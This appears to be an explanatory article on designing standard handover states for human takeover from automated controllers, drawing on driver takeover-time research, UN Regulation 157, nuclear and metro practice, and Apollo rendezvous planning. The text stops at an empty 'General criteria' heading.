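# Predictable handover states for human takeover from automated controllers

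## What a handover state is and why people need one

Many machines run under automatic control most of the time. In aircraft, chemical plants, spacecraft and some cars, a person may need to take over when the automatic system breaks or reaches its limits. Designers can leave the circumstances of that change to chance, or they can arrange for it to happen in a standard situation that people have rehearsed, as Apollo's planners did for rendezvous in lunar orbit.

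On 24 March 2026 the cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov manually steered an uncrewed cargo ship, Progress MS-33, to the International Space Station because an antenna of the ship's automatic docking radar had failed to unfold, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026). When a pilot takes the controls, the ship should be close enough to see and slow enough to steer, with the port in the camera's view and propellant left for the approach. It also helps a lot if the pilot has flown from the same position before.

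### The terms

The handover state is the controlled system's position, speed, attitude (which way it points), settings and surroundings at the moment a person takes control. A takeover happens when a person takes control from an automatic system, whether the person or the system starts it.

Writers on automated driving use "takeover" and "handover" loosely. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found the two words used as synonyms, for different parts of the same event, and sometimes for any change of control. They propose keeping "takeover" for what the driver does and "handover" for what the automation does to support it, as two processes that run in parallel. A European glossary entry, FAME's *Takeover* (2025), still uses the two as synonyms. The distinction is useful here because the automation's work ends in the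 handover state and the person's work begins from it.

A car drives itself on the motorway and gives control to the driver one kilometre before the exit. The designers plan for it to be in the exit lane at 100 km/h, 60 metres behind the next vehicle. This is the nominal handover state, the one that occurs when there are no errors or disturbances. In practice, there may be a gust of wind, a lorry may cut in, or the speed sensor may read slightly high. The car then arrives at 93 km/h, or 35 metres behind the lorry, or occasionally one lane too far over. The spread of actual states around the nominal one is the dispersion. The arrival range is the full set of states in which the automation actually hands over.

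A trained driver reaches the exit without trouble from most of those states. But many drivers will miss it or force their way across if they start in the wrong lane with 400 metres to go and solid traffic alongside. The manageable range is the set of states from which a trained person completes the task with the required reliability, say 999 times in 1,000.

"Completes the task" is a stricter test than "stays safe". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, distinguishes recovering to a safe state from restoring the conditions for reaching the goal, and notes that the first does not guarantee the second. For example, a cargo spacecraft that is stationary 200 metres from a space station is safe, but a pilot cannot dock it if it has too little propellant for the approach.

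### Why takeover is hard

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes people worse at taking over.

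One reason is that manual skill fades without use, starting with timing and the sense of how large a correction to make. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output oscillates around the target. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. If the process then oscillates after a takeover, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. Takeover also requires more skill than ordinary running because something has usually gone wrong by then.

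The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Someone controlling the plant by hand has predictions about what it will do next and decisions already partly made, and these take time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop them. An operator who must take over and act at once has very little information to act on. Operators can't solve this by watching closely during automatic control, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

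Automation can also hide the fault. If a tank has a slow leak and a controller holds its level constant, the controller opens the inlet valve wider as the leak grows, and the level gauge does not move. The level begins to fall only once the valve is fully open. By then the leak is large and the controller cannot increase the inflow any further. Bainbridge called this camouflage, because the controller's corrections hide the trend until it is beyond control.

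Of these problems, a standard handover state helps most with fading skill, because a person can practise one short sequence from one starting point far more often than every sequence from every starting point. It also helps with the missing picture, since the operator knows much of it in advance. It helps less with camouflage, because the tank at its nominal level looks the same whether the valve is half open or nearly wide open. An operator who takes over with the valve nearly wide open will find unexpectedly little room to open it further. The definition of the handover state therefore has to include settings as well as position and speed.

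### The condition that a design has to meet

Call the arrival range A and the manageable range M. The design condition is that A lies inside M:

A ⊆ M

Every state in which the automation may hand over (the set A) has to be one that the person can handle (the set M). Designers can meet this condition by shrinking A, with a better controller or a path on which errors fade. They can also widen M, with training or better displays. They often do both.

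Robotics has a formal counterpart. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, had a robot arm with a flat paddle bounce a thrown ping-pong ball along, knock it over a beam and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. No single controller could do all of this. Each one had a domain D, the set of ball states from which it works, and a goal G, the state to which it brings the ball. They said that one controller "prepares" another when the goal of the first lies inside the domain of the second:

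G(Φ₁) ⊂ D(Φ₂)

The construction starts with the controller that achieves the final task and works backwards, adding every controller that prepares it, then every controller that prepares those, and so on. While the robot runs, the program checks this list from the goal end and activates the first controller whose domain contains the ball's current state. In theory, a ball that starts anywhere in the combined domains ends up at the goal.

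The juggling controller left the ball with too much vertical energy for the controller that holds it still on the paddle. The team put a catching controller between them to drain that energy and produce a starting state that the holding controller could use. The automatic phase before a planned takeover likewise produces a starting state that a person can use.

With carefully introduced balls and a theoretically correct set of controllers, 49 of 60 runs succeeded. Five failed as the ball crossed the beam and six between catching and holding. The theory is optimistic because its "prepares" relation compares one controller's goal, which is a nominal state, with the next controller's domain. Real balls arrived scattered around that state, and some fell outside the domain. Burridge and colleagues then restricted the catching controller to a smaller set of starting states. To recover stray balls,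 they added backup controllers that had wide domains but were unproven in theory. With these changes, 57 of 60 runs succeeded. Many more catches failed, but the backups recovered 52 of them.

A narrow entry condition takes longer to meet, though. In the first set of runs, the ball spent an average of 9.8 of 17.6 seconds bouncing in front of the beam before it happened to enter the small set of states from which the robot could launch it across. Designers who require a narrow handover state should expect similar delays.

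The same condition applies to learned robot skills. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, trained simulated robots to assemble furniture, with a separate learned skill for each step. Earlier methods widened each skill's set of starting states until it covered wherever the previous skill might end. But a skill that starts from more states tends to end in more states, so the next skill's starting set has to be wider still. Lee and colleagues combined widening with a reward for ending each skill near states from which the next one had succeeded. Compared with widening alone, this raised the success rate from 0% to 56% on a chair and from 59% to 87% on a table.

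The snowball effect matters less when a person takes over, because the person usually finishes the job and nobody has to continue from where they stop. Training can widen the range of states a person can take over from, but it takes time and wears off. *BOSS* (2025), a robotics benchmark paper, observes that skill-chaining methods assume designers can keep retuning the skills they join. That assumption is doubtful when one of the skills is a person's.

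### When the next controller is a person

Burridge's team could not calculate their domains exactly either. They estimated them from experiments and simulation, then chose ellipsoids of ball states that looked conservative. Their paddle controller was the same on every run, but people differ from one another and the same person varies from day to day, so M has no sharp boundary. It has to be defined in terms of probability, as the set of states from which at least a proportion p of takeovers succeed.

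Car makers already treat the driver this way. The safety standard ISO 26262 sorts hazardous events into four classes of "controllability", from C0 to C3, by how probable it is that a driver can avoid the harm (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). The arrival range has no hard limit either, because a rare gust can always push the machine further out. The condition A ⊆ M therefore becomes a limit on the chance of a failed takeover, which is at most the chance that the handover falls outside M plus the failure rate 1 − p allowed inside it. If one handover in 1,000 falls outside M and p is 0.999, at most about two takeovers in 1,000 fail.

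Showing that p is 0.999 takes many trials. Shinde and colleagues, who propose a similar measure for cars that hand over to a backup system instead of a driver, would grade it by the lower confidence bound on the success rate, because a success rate alone proves little. The same caution applies to human takeovers. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, for one kind of starting state and one population of operators. Nobody will run that many trials for every state a machine might be in, but doing so for a handful of states is conceivable. This is a second argument for a standard state, besides its benefit to the person at the controls.

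Fatigue and practice both move the edge of M. In *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance in a manual spacecraft docking task* (Piechowski, Kalkoffen and colleagues, 2024), 62 people with no docking experience used a simulator modelled on the Russian remote-control system, once after a normal night and once after about 24 hours awake. Their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.78 when rested and 0.74 when sleep-deprived. The loss appeared only at the harder levels, which included the approach and docking contact. Practice mattered at least as much, with accuracy rising from 0.73 in the first session to 0.79 in the second. These figures probably overstate the participants' accuracy, because the analysis left out 56 of the 856 runs, those in which the pilot strayed more than 200 metres from the station. A designer drawing the edge of M would want those runs counted. Most participants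 were students, so the size of the effects may not carry over to cosmonauts. But *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* also reports that isolation combined with sleep loss lowered the success rate of manual docking, while isolation alone did not.

Reaction times vary even more widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the average time from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in the shorter time and 550 metres in the longer. Within studies, some drivers also need far longer than the average, so a range based on the average driver leaves them out. Drivers then need more time after their first input to regain steady control. *A review and framework of control authority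 transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) describes an experiment in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to resume and stabilise control. A car at 100 km/h covers 1.1 kilometres in that time, more than the motorway example allowed.

What a person can see also limits when they can take over. Russian spacecraft brake towards the station along paths that would miss it if the engines failed, and on these paths the crew lacks complete information about the relative motion. Flight rules therefore permit a switch to manual control only during final braking, the fly-around or docking, according to *Automated and Manual Approach to Russian Orbital Station* (Chudinov, Murtazin and colleagues, 2023). A skilled pilot might well manage the ship from further out with a better view. In this case the display and the approach path determine the edge of M, and engineers can change both.

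### A known state and a known moment

A system can let people predict when they will take over without letting them predict the situation they will face, or the reverse. The car in the motorway example hands control to its driver at a place known well ahead, but the situation there depends on traffic. A drone that climbs to a fixed height and hovers before calling its operator may call at any time, but the operator nearly always takes over in the same situation.

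Some research focuses on the timing of the handover. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes using automated planning and formal reasoning to predict when a handover will be needed, so that the person gets more notice. Notice matters most when the automation initiates the handover. Lu and de Winter classify transitions by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards. Drivers who decide to take over have usually had some time to prepare, but drivers who are asked to by the automation may have had none, and a poor response can lead to a serious accident.

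Kud-Sverchkov had nearly two days' notice. Another cosmonaut, Gennady Padalka, had far less in July 2009. The Register's *Space freighter flipped to manual for ISS dock* (2009) reported that he took over a Progress about ten minutes before docking, when its radar guidance failed to line up properly. That docking succeeded too, so long notice is not always necessary. Notice gives a person time to build the picture that Bainbridge described, and a standard handover state leaves them less to work out. The operator of a plant that changes slowly can often take a quarter of an hour to do this, but a driver at motorway speed almost never can, and so depends far more on finding a familiar situation.

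## Deciding which takeovers to plan for

Designers first list the events after which a person might have to take control. The automatic phase may come to its planned end, as when a car nears its motorway exit. The automation may reach one of its limits, such as heavy rain or missing lane markings. A part may fail. The person may also decide to take over.

For each event, the designers compare how long the machine can safely carry on alone with how long the person needs to take over. If a car's sensors detect roadworks 250 metres ahead, for example, the car reaches them in 7 seconds at 130 km/h and in 15 seconds at 60 km/h. A car whose map shows the roadworks can issue a takeover request a minute or two earlier, at a place and speed that its designers prefer. Better information therefore lets designers plan for some events that would otherwise be surprises, and planned events are the easiest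 to give a standard handover state.

### How long drivers need

The time budget is the time from a takeover request until the person must be in control. In a review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues compare it with the takeover time, which ends at the driver's first deliberate input. Experimenters usually define that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%.

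The largest earlier meta-analysis is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), which covers 129 studies. The mean takeover times in those studies averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers took longer when they held a phone or tablet or did something that took their eyes off the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

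Figures from real cars can be much lower. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. But those drivers were testing the cars and their job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading would respond.

Takeover times bunch together at the short end and have a long tail of slow responses. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), which the review tabulates, older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A lognormal curve has roughly the right shape for such data. For a mean m and a standard deviation s, its two parameters are

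σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

and the share of drivers who need longer than a budget of B seconds is

1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the older readers, σ is about 0.41 and μ about 1.38, which gives these results:

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average across all studies) | 83% |
| 4.33 s (this group's own mean) | 42% |
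| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1.2% |
| 14 s | 0.1% |

A time budget equal to this group's mean would be too short for two drivers in five. Allowing enough time for 999 drivers in 1,000 requires about 14 seconds, more than three times the mean. The share of late drivers depends heavily on the lognormal curve's long tail. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would leave only 0.1% of drivers late at 10 seconds, about a twelfth of the lognormal figure. No experiment of ordinary size can show which curve is right that far into the tail, and neither curve accounts for drivers who have fallen asleep.

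Liang and colleagues define the budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for steadying the car and dealing with whatever lies ahead. They subtracted the takeover times from the budgets that ten studies recommended and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer figure is less reliable than it looks, because in eight of the eleven studies in their table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. If the longest budget a study tested was 7 seconds, for example, it can show that 7 is better than 4 but not whether 12 would be better than 7.

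Very long budgets also have drawbacks. Drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They also use some of the extra time. In one experiment in the review, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. A designer therefore cannot measure takeover times in an emergency and assume that drivers will be as quick when they have longer. However, elderly drivers in one study preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one.

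Liang and colleagues favour adaptive time budgets, which would give more notice to a driver the car predicts will be slow. The method needs a good prediction for each driver and an event that the car can foresee. If the sensors have only just detected the obstacle, the car can't give more notice unless it slows down.

### Handing over in motion, stopping first, or never handing over

A direct handover in motion lets the journey continue and avoids leaving a stationary vehicle in traffic. Some machines, such as aeroplanes in flight, allow nothing else because they cannot stop. But the person has to be ready in time, in every state the automation may hand over. Direct handover suits planned events best, because the automation can issue the takeover request early and bring the machine to a steady state before the person takes over.

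The automation can also take the machine to a stable state first and let the person take over from there. In automated driving this state is called the minimal risk condition, and it is usually a stop. The person then has as long as they need, and much of the handover state is the same every time because the speed is zero and nothing changes quickly. But the automation must still work well enough to reach that state, perhaps just after something has failed. Designers often give this job to a simpler backup controller, especially when the main controller is learned. Stopping can also be dangerous, and a machine that stops often is not very useful.

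Some designers leave out the handover altogether. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. The Straits Times' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab robotaxi for personal use* (2026) reports that the company invited selected customers to buy one for personal use on 13 November 2026. The passenger needs no driving skill or time budget, but the automation has to handle every event itself or stop somewhere and wait for help. That is much easier on roads the company knows, and Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for 'select' customers* reports that the privately owned cars will work only in supported service areas. The American road safety regulator is investigating whether a car without manual controls meets federal standards.

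One machine can use different options for different events. A car might hand over control while moving as it reaches its exit, stop by itself when a sensor fails, and brake for a pedestrian without accepting input from its passenger. If an event leaves people too little time to take over and the automation cannot reach a stable state, the designers have to keep the machine out of the conditions in which that event occurs.

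### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The rules for automated lane keeping provide for a handover while the car is moving, with a stop as the fallback. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which the current series of amendments raised to 130 km/h from 4 January 2023.

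When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. The event determines when the demand has to start:

| Event | Examples | When the car must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, a load falling from a lorry | On detection |
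| Failure | A sensor stops working | On detection; after a severe failure the car may start to stop at once |
| Driver not ready | Empty seat, unbuckled belt, no sign of alertness | At once for the seat or belt; after a warning of up to 15 seconds for alertness |

The car keeps driving during the demand and may slow down, but it must not normally stop. It also shuts off films and other distractions on its built-in screens, and within 4 seconds it has to make the warning stronger and add a vibration or jolt. The driver can take over by holding the steering wheel, as long as the car confirms they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

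If the driver does nothing, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of emergency braking. The car stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes by itself, in which case it heads for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. The system then switches off and stays unavailable until the next time the driver starts the car. The car does not move again until the driver acts.

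A car that holds 130 km/h for 10 seconds covers 361 metres, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 163. It therefore has to request a takeover at least 524 metres before a planned event, unless it slows down during the demand. At 60 km/h the distance is 201 metres, and gentler braking lengthens both distances.

Ten seconds is near the upper end of the budgets researchers recommend, but in the worked example 1.2% of a slow group still had not taken over by then. Under the regulation, a late driver usually ends up in a stationary car instead of a crash. The budget can therefore be shorter than the slowest driver needs, as long as stopping is safe enough and does not happen too often. However, a live motorway lane is a poor place to stop. The driver who eventually responds has to pull away from a standstill into fast traffic, which may be harder than the takeover they missed.

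The driver has less protection after a severe failure. The system may then be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, and it only has to aim for a safe transition back to the driver. The car may begin to stop immediately, so the driver is not guaranteed 10 seconds to take over.

The time limits add up when a driver falls asleep. The car may wait up to 30 seconds after the last signs of alertness before it treats the driver as unavailable. It may then warn for 15 seconds before it issues the transition demand, and it must wait at least 10 more before it begins its final stop. That makes 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, during which the automation has to drive safely without human help.

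Regulation No. 157 specifies parts of the handover state as well as its timing. The system has to operate the wipers, demisters and lights as the driver will need them. It should also avoid starting an ordinary lane change if a transition demand is expected partway through. But the regulation sets no standard speed or distance to the next vehicle at takeover. The car monitors where the driver is looking but cannot check whether they have understood the traffic. The minimum wait of 10 seconds is only a quarter of the time that drivers needed to stabilise control in the experiment that Lu and de Winter describe.

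GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements to the current series, on subjects such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. None of its summaries mentions a change to the 10 seconds. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum amended roughly 90 more regulations so they would still work for fully automated vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

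### The newer UN rules and the cars on sale

At the same meeting, the forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving systems. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that draft Regulation No. 185 will be considered adopted and take effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object. CTV News (2026) quotes a UN official who expects this to happen in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement, but they voted for the same rules under a second one.

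The new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the maker's safety management, monitoring of cars on the road and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This suits takeovers in that no single number of seconds fits every driver and road. But a maker can also write a persuasive safety case based on an average. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told the US regulator that safety cases need independent assessment. It also wants crash reports to show whether the system had asked the driver to intervene or had started to move to a minimal risk condition. Such reports would provide evidence on real takeovers that simulators cannot.

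A proposed amendment from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also change the wording of one table, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with a fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. "Mitigated" more accurately describes the risk when a car has stopped in a motorway lane.

For now, few drivers can buy a car that works this way. A Level 3 car lets the driver look away until it signals them to take over. In Germany, only the BMW 7 Series and Mercedes's S-Class and EQS offered such a system, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes also sold the only one for private cars in the United States, but had shelved it for the time being by January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW then planned to leave its system out of the updated 7 Series in April, according to electrive's *Following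 Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). In late 2026, no new private car with a Level 3 system appears to be on sale in either country.

According to S&P Global (2026), customers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for equipment that worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, until recently at no more than 60 km/h. It also deactivated regularly, and each time the person had to take over the driving. Strict operating limits make each takeover easier, because they keep the speed low and the road simple, but they also make takeovers more frequent. The makers found that too few people wanted to pay for such equipment.

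Other makers still plan to sell such cars. General Motors plans to start with an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen is testing a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

### Nuclear plants and driverless trains

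Operators of nuclear plants have minutes instead of seconds to act. When instruments detect a serious fault, automatic protection shuts the reactor down within seconds and starts emergency cooling if needed. Designers make this protection sufficient for a fixed period even if the operators do nothing. Safety analysts may "credit" an operator's action, meaning assume that someone carries it out, only if it comes after that period.

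The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times before a safety analysis can rely on operator action, based on the kind of event and the number of separate steps the operator has to perform. German rules and British regulators generally use 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, and often do.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also asks for a margin over measured times. In NUREG-1852 (2007), its guidance on manual actions during fires, it asks plants to demonstrate how long a crew takes and then add time for what the demonstration could not reproduce, including differences between crews. This has the same form as a takeover time plus a buffer. The margin is easier to provide in a plant than in a car, because a larger water tank or another automatic pump gives the crew more time. A car at speed can gain time only by sensing further ahead or slowing down.

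People may act even during a long period when they don't need to. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the automatic emergency cooling gave operators time, but they misread the state of the reactor and cut the cooling back within about five minutes of the first fault.

The standard handover state in driverless metros is a stopped train. A train that loses track of its position or loses its link to the control system brakes to a halt. If staff cannot restart it from the control centre, someone goes to the train, opens a driving panel and drives it to the next station manually, slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, often at around 25 km/h. The low speed widens the range of situations the driver can manage, because even someone out of practice has time to correct a mistake.

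This takeover needs no time budget, since the train can stand still until the driver arrives. Stopping is safer for a train than for a car because the signalling system keeps other trains away. Stopping delays passengers, who may have to wait in a tunnel, but a metro can accept the delays if such failures are rare.

### The EU AI Act's stop requirement

European law requires a stop of this kind for some uses of AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in electricity or water supply. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

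The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since come into force, as reported in a headline carried by ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It does not bind carmakers directly, because cars come under vehicle approval law, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

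Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a time budget. For a factory robot, the safe state may be a stop with the brakes on. A system that controls a city's water supply cannot switch off, because the pumps have to keep running. Its designers have to choose the pressures, flows and valve positions it should leave behind, and check that an operator can run the network by hand from that state.

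## Choosing the state in which control changes hands

Apollo's planners faced this kind of choice for the return from the Moon's surface. Two astronauts lifted off in the lunar module while a third waited in the command and service module, which orbited 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres) above the Moon and would take all three home. The lunar module entered a lower orbit, climbed to the waiting craft and docked with it. A computer calculated most of the manoeuvres, but a pilot flew the last few miles by hand and had to be ready to take over earlier if the computer failed.

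In the early 1960s NASA planned for spacecraft to fly straight from the surface to the rendezvous point. The direction and speed of the final approach would have depended on the moment of lift-off and on errors in the ascent, so crews could not have relied on practising a single approach. *Apollo Experience Report* (Alexander and Becker, 1973) describes how planners replaced this with a standard final approach that a pilot could control by hand, using only the craft's small thrusters. The planners ruled out braking with a main engine because the pilot would have lost sight of the target.

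### The start of the final approach

In the new plan, the lunar module first entered a coelliptic orbit, which keeps a nearly constant height difference from the target's orbit. A craft in a lower orbit moves faster, so the module gained on its target from behind and below, and the crew saw the target climb slowly up the sky ahead of them. When the target was about 27 degrees above the horizontal, the module fired its thrusters to accelerate towards it, a burn called terminal phase initiation (TPI). The module then coasted upwards, making two small corrections, and the pilot began braking by hand about 4 nautical miles from the target.

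A person might therefore take over at the start of braking in a normal flight, or at TPI if the computer had failed. Fixing the conditions at TPI made both points predictable.

The planners set the height difference at 15 nautical miles (28 kilometres) and expected errors to change it by about 7 either way. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, the standard linear approximation for motion near an orbiting target, help to explain this choice. Because they are linear, doubling the height difference doubles every distance and speed in the approach but leaves the angles and times unchanged. If h is the height difference and the target moves around its orbit at n radians per second, the module drifts towards the target before the burn at

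v = 1.5 n h

For a target 26.6 degrees above the horizontal and a meeting after the target has travelled another 130 degrees around the Moon, the equations give a burn of

ΔV ≈ 0.30 n h

which points almost exactly at the target. If the pilot did not brake, the module would arrive at about 0.40 n h. At Apollo's height n is about 0.00088, so a height difference of 15 nautical miles gives a burn of 24 feet per second (7 m/s). The planned figure for Apollo 11 was 25, according to Goodman (2009), in *Introduction To Space Shuttle Rendezvous Guidance, Navigation, and Control*.

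| Height difference (nautical miles) | Burn (ft/s) | Arrival speed without braking (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 15 | 24 | 32 |
| 22 | 36 | 47 |
| 50 | about 80 | about 100 |

Each of the module's thrusters pushed with 100 pounds of force, and the module weighed about 5,000 pounds once back in orbit (Hackler, Brickel and colleagues, 1968, *Lunar Module Pilot Control Considerations*). Two thrusters would slow it by about 1.3 feet per second every second. Stopping from 32 feet per second would therefore take about 25 seconds and 400 feet, but stopping from 100 would take 78 seconds and almost 4,000 feet. An early plan had allowed height differences of up to 50 nautical miles, which the planners at first thought the thrusters could handle. In early 1968, when they knew the hardware better, they found that the thrusters were too weak. Alexander and Becker put the practical limit at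 22 to 25 nautical miles. Above that, braking became hard to control, especially if the larger craft had to come to the rescue.

Small height differences also caused trouble, because below 7 or 8 nautical miles the approach rapidly became more sensitive to errors that left the module closing too slowly. At 7 nautical miles the burn is only 11 feet per second, so an error of 1 foot per second is 9% of it, compared with 4% at the planned height difference. A smaller difference also makes the timing less certain. If the module is 5 nautical miles further back than planned, it reaches the 27-degree point about 4 minutes late with a height difference of 15 nautical miles, but 9 minutes late with a difference of 7. NASA had already met this trade-off on Gemini, the two-person programme before Apollo. Kramer, Aldrin and Hayes explain in *Onboard Operations for Rendezvous* that a larger separation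 made the time of the burn more certain but used more propellant.

The crew started the burn when the angle reached 27 degrees. Gemini's planners had considered several other cues, including the clock, the distance to the target and the closing speed. Goodman reports that distance, closing speed and angle tolerated errors in the approach equally well. The planners chose the angle because equipment failures were least likely to prevent a crew from measuring it. They could also choose its value so that the burn pointed straight at the target.

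Waiting for an angle also compensates for errors in position. If the module is running late, it burns late, and the target then follows the usual path across the sky. The burn could happen several minutes early or late without changing the angles the pilot saw afterwards.

The planners had to compromise on how far around the Moon the target would travel between the burn and the meeting. If the two craft's orbits lie in exactly the same plane, 180 degrees uses the least propellant. But if the planes differ slightly, a journey of nearly 180 degrees uses far more. The start, the Moon's centre and the meeting point then lie almost on one line, so even a small sideways offset forces the path into a steeply tilted plane. The planners wanted to stay at least 30 to 40 degrees below 180. Below about 120 degrees, propellant use rose again and the crew had too little time. They first chose 140 degrees,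 then changed to 130 because the direction to the target rotated less during the final approach at 130.

This slow rotation makes the last part of the rendezvous easy to fly by hand. If another ship gets closer while its bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide. The pilot wants to stay on such a collision course until it is time to brake. In the Clohessy–Wiltshire solution for Apollo's values, the direction to the target changes by only about 4 degrees against the stars during the last 23 minutes. If the target drifts much faster than this, the pilot knows something is wrong and can tell from the drift which way to correct.

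The handover state also included the lighting. Planners originally scheduled TPI 20 minutes before the craft entered darkness, which gave the best views for tracking before and after the burn. This put braking in the dark, which they accepted because the lunar module carried a tracking light and each craft had its own way of measuring distance. When a longer timetable pushed TPI to the middle of the dark period, braking moved into sunlight. If the burn then slipped by more than about 12 minutes, the crew would have to look straight into the Sun during part of the braking. Alexander and Becker recommend keeping the target at least about 30 degrees from the Sun.

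### Flying it without the computer

These choices gave the pilot a simple rule to follow if the computer had no solution. The pilot turned the module to face the target, waited until the target was about 27 degrees above the horizontal and fired towards it. The burn was about 1.6 feet per second for each nautical mile of estimated height difference. A 10% error in the estimate made the burn about 2.4 feet per second too large or too small, which the crew could fix with the later corrections.

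During braking, the pilot stopped any sideways drift of the target against the stars by thrusting in the direction of the drift. The pilot also slowed down at set distances, which astronauts called braking gates. Goodman gives the gates for Apollo 11:

| Distance to target (ft) | Closing speed (ft/s) | Time to target at that speed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 30 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 150 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 150 |
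| 600 | 5 | 120 |

The pilot only had to compare two numbers at each gate. A pilot who was on schedule still had at least two minutes before reaching the target, and stopping took less than half a minute even from the fastest speed in the table.

On Gemini, crews carried paper charts for working out the burns by hand. Kramer and colleagues, including the astronaut Edwin Aldrin, write that there were too many combinations of full and partial failures to train for them all. They prepared procedures only for the complete loss of the radar, the computer or the inertial platform, which measures the craft's attitude. In a partial failure, the crew used whatever data was still good. Losing the platform was the hardest case in training, because the crew could not measure angles accurately late in the approach. Without the radar, crews had no other source of distance, so they could usually calculate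 only upward or downward corrections and could not correct their speed along the line to the target.

After its first rendezvous, the Gemini X crew manually approached a second target, which had been in orbit since Gemini VIII and had no working lights or radar aids. They had no automatic guidance for the approach and relied on charts and on seeing the target in sunlight. The target was visible for only about 27 minutes of each orbit, so the planners shortened the approach to 80 degrees of orbital travel and reduced the height difference to 7 nautical miles. These changes kept the closing speed about the same as in the usual approach, so the crew could use a similar braking schedule. The rendezvous succeeded, and it is better evidence for manual backups than Apollo's record, because the Apollo craft worked well enough that no crew had to fly the emergency rendezvous procedures.

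### General criteria

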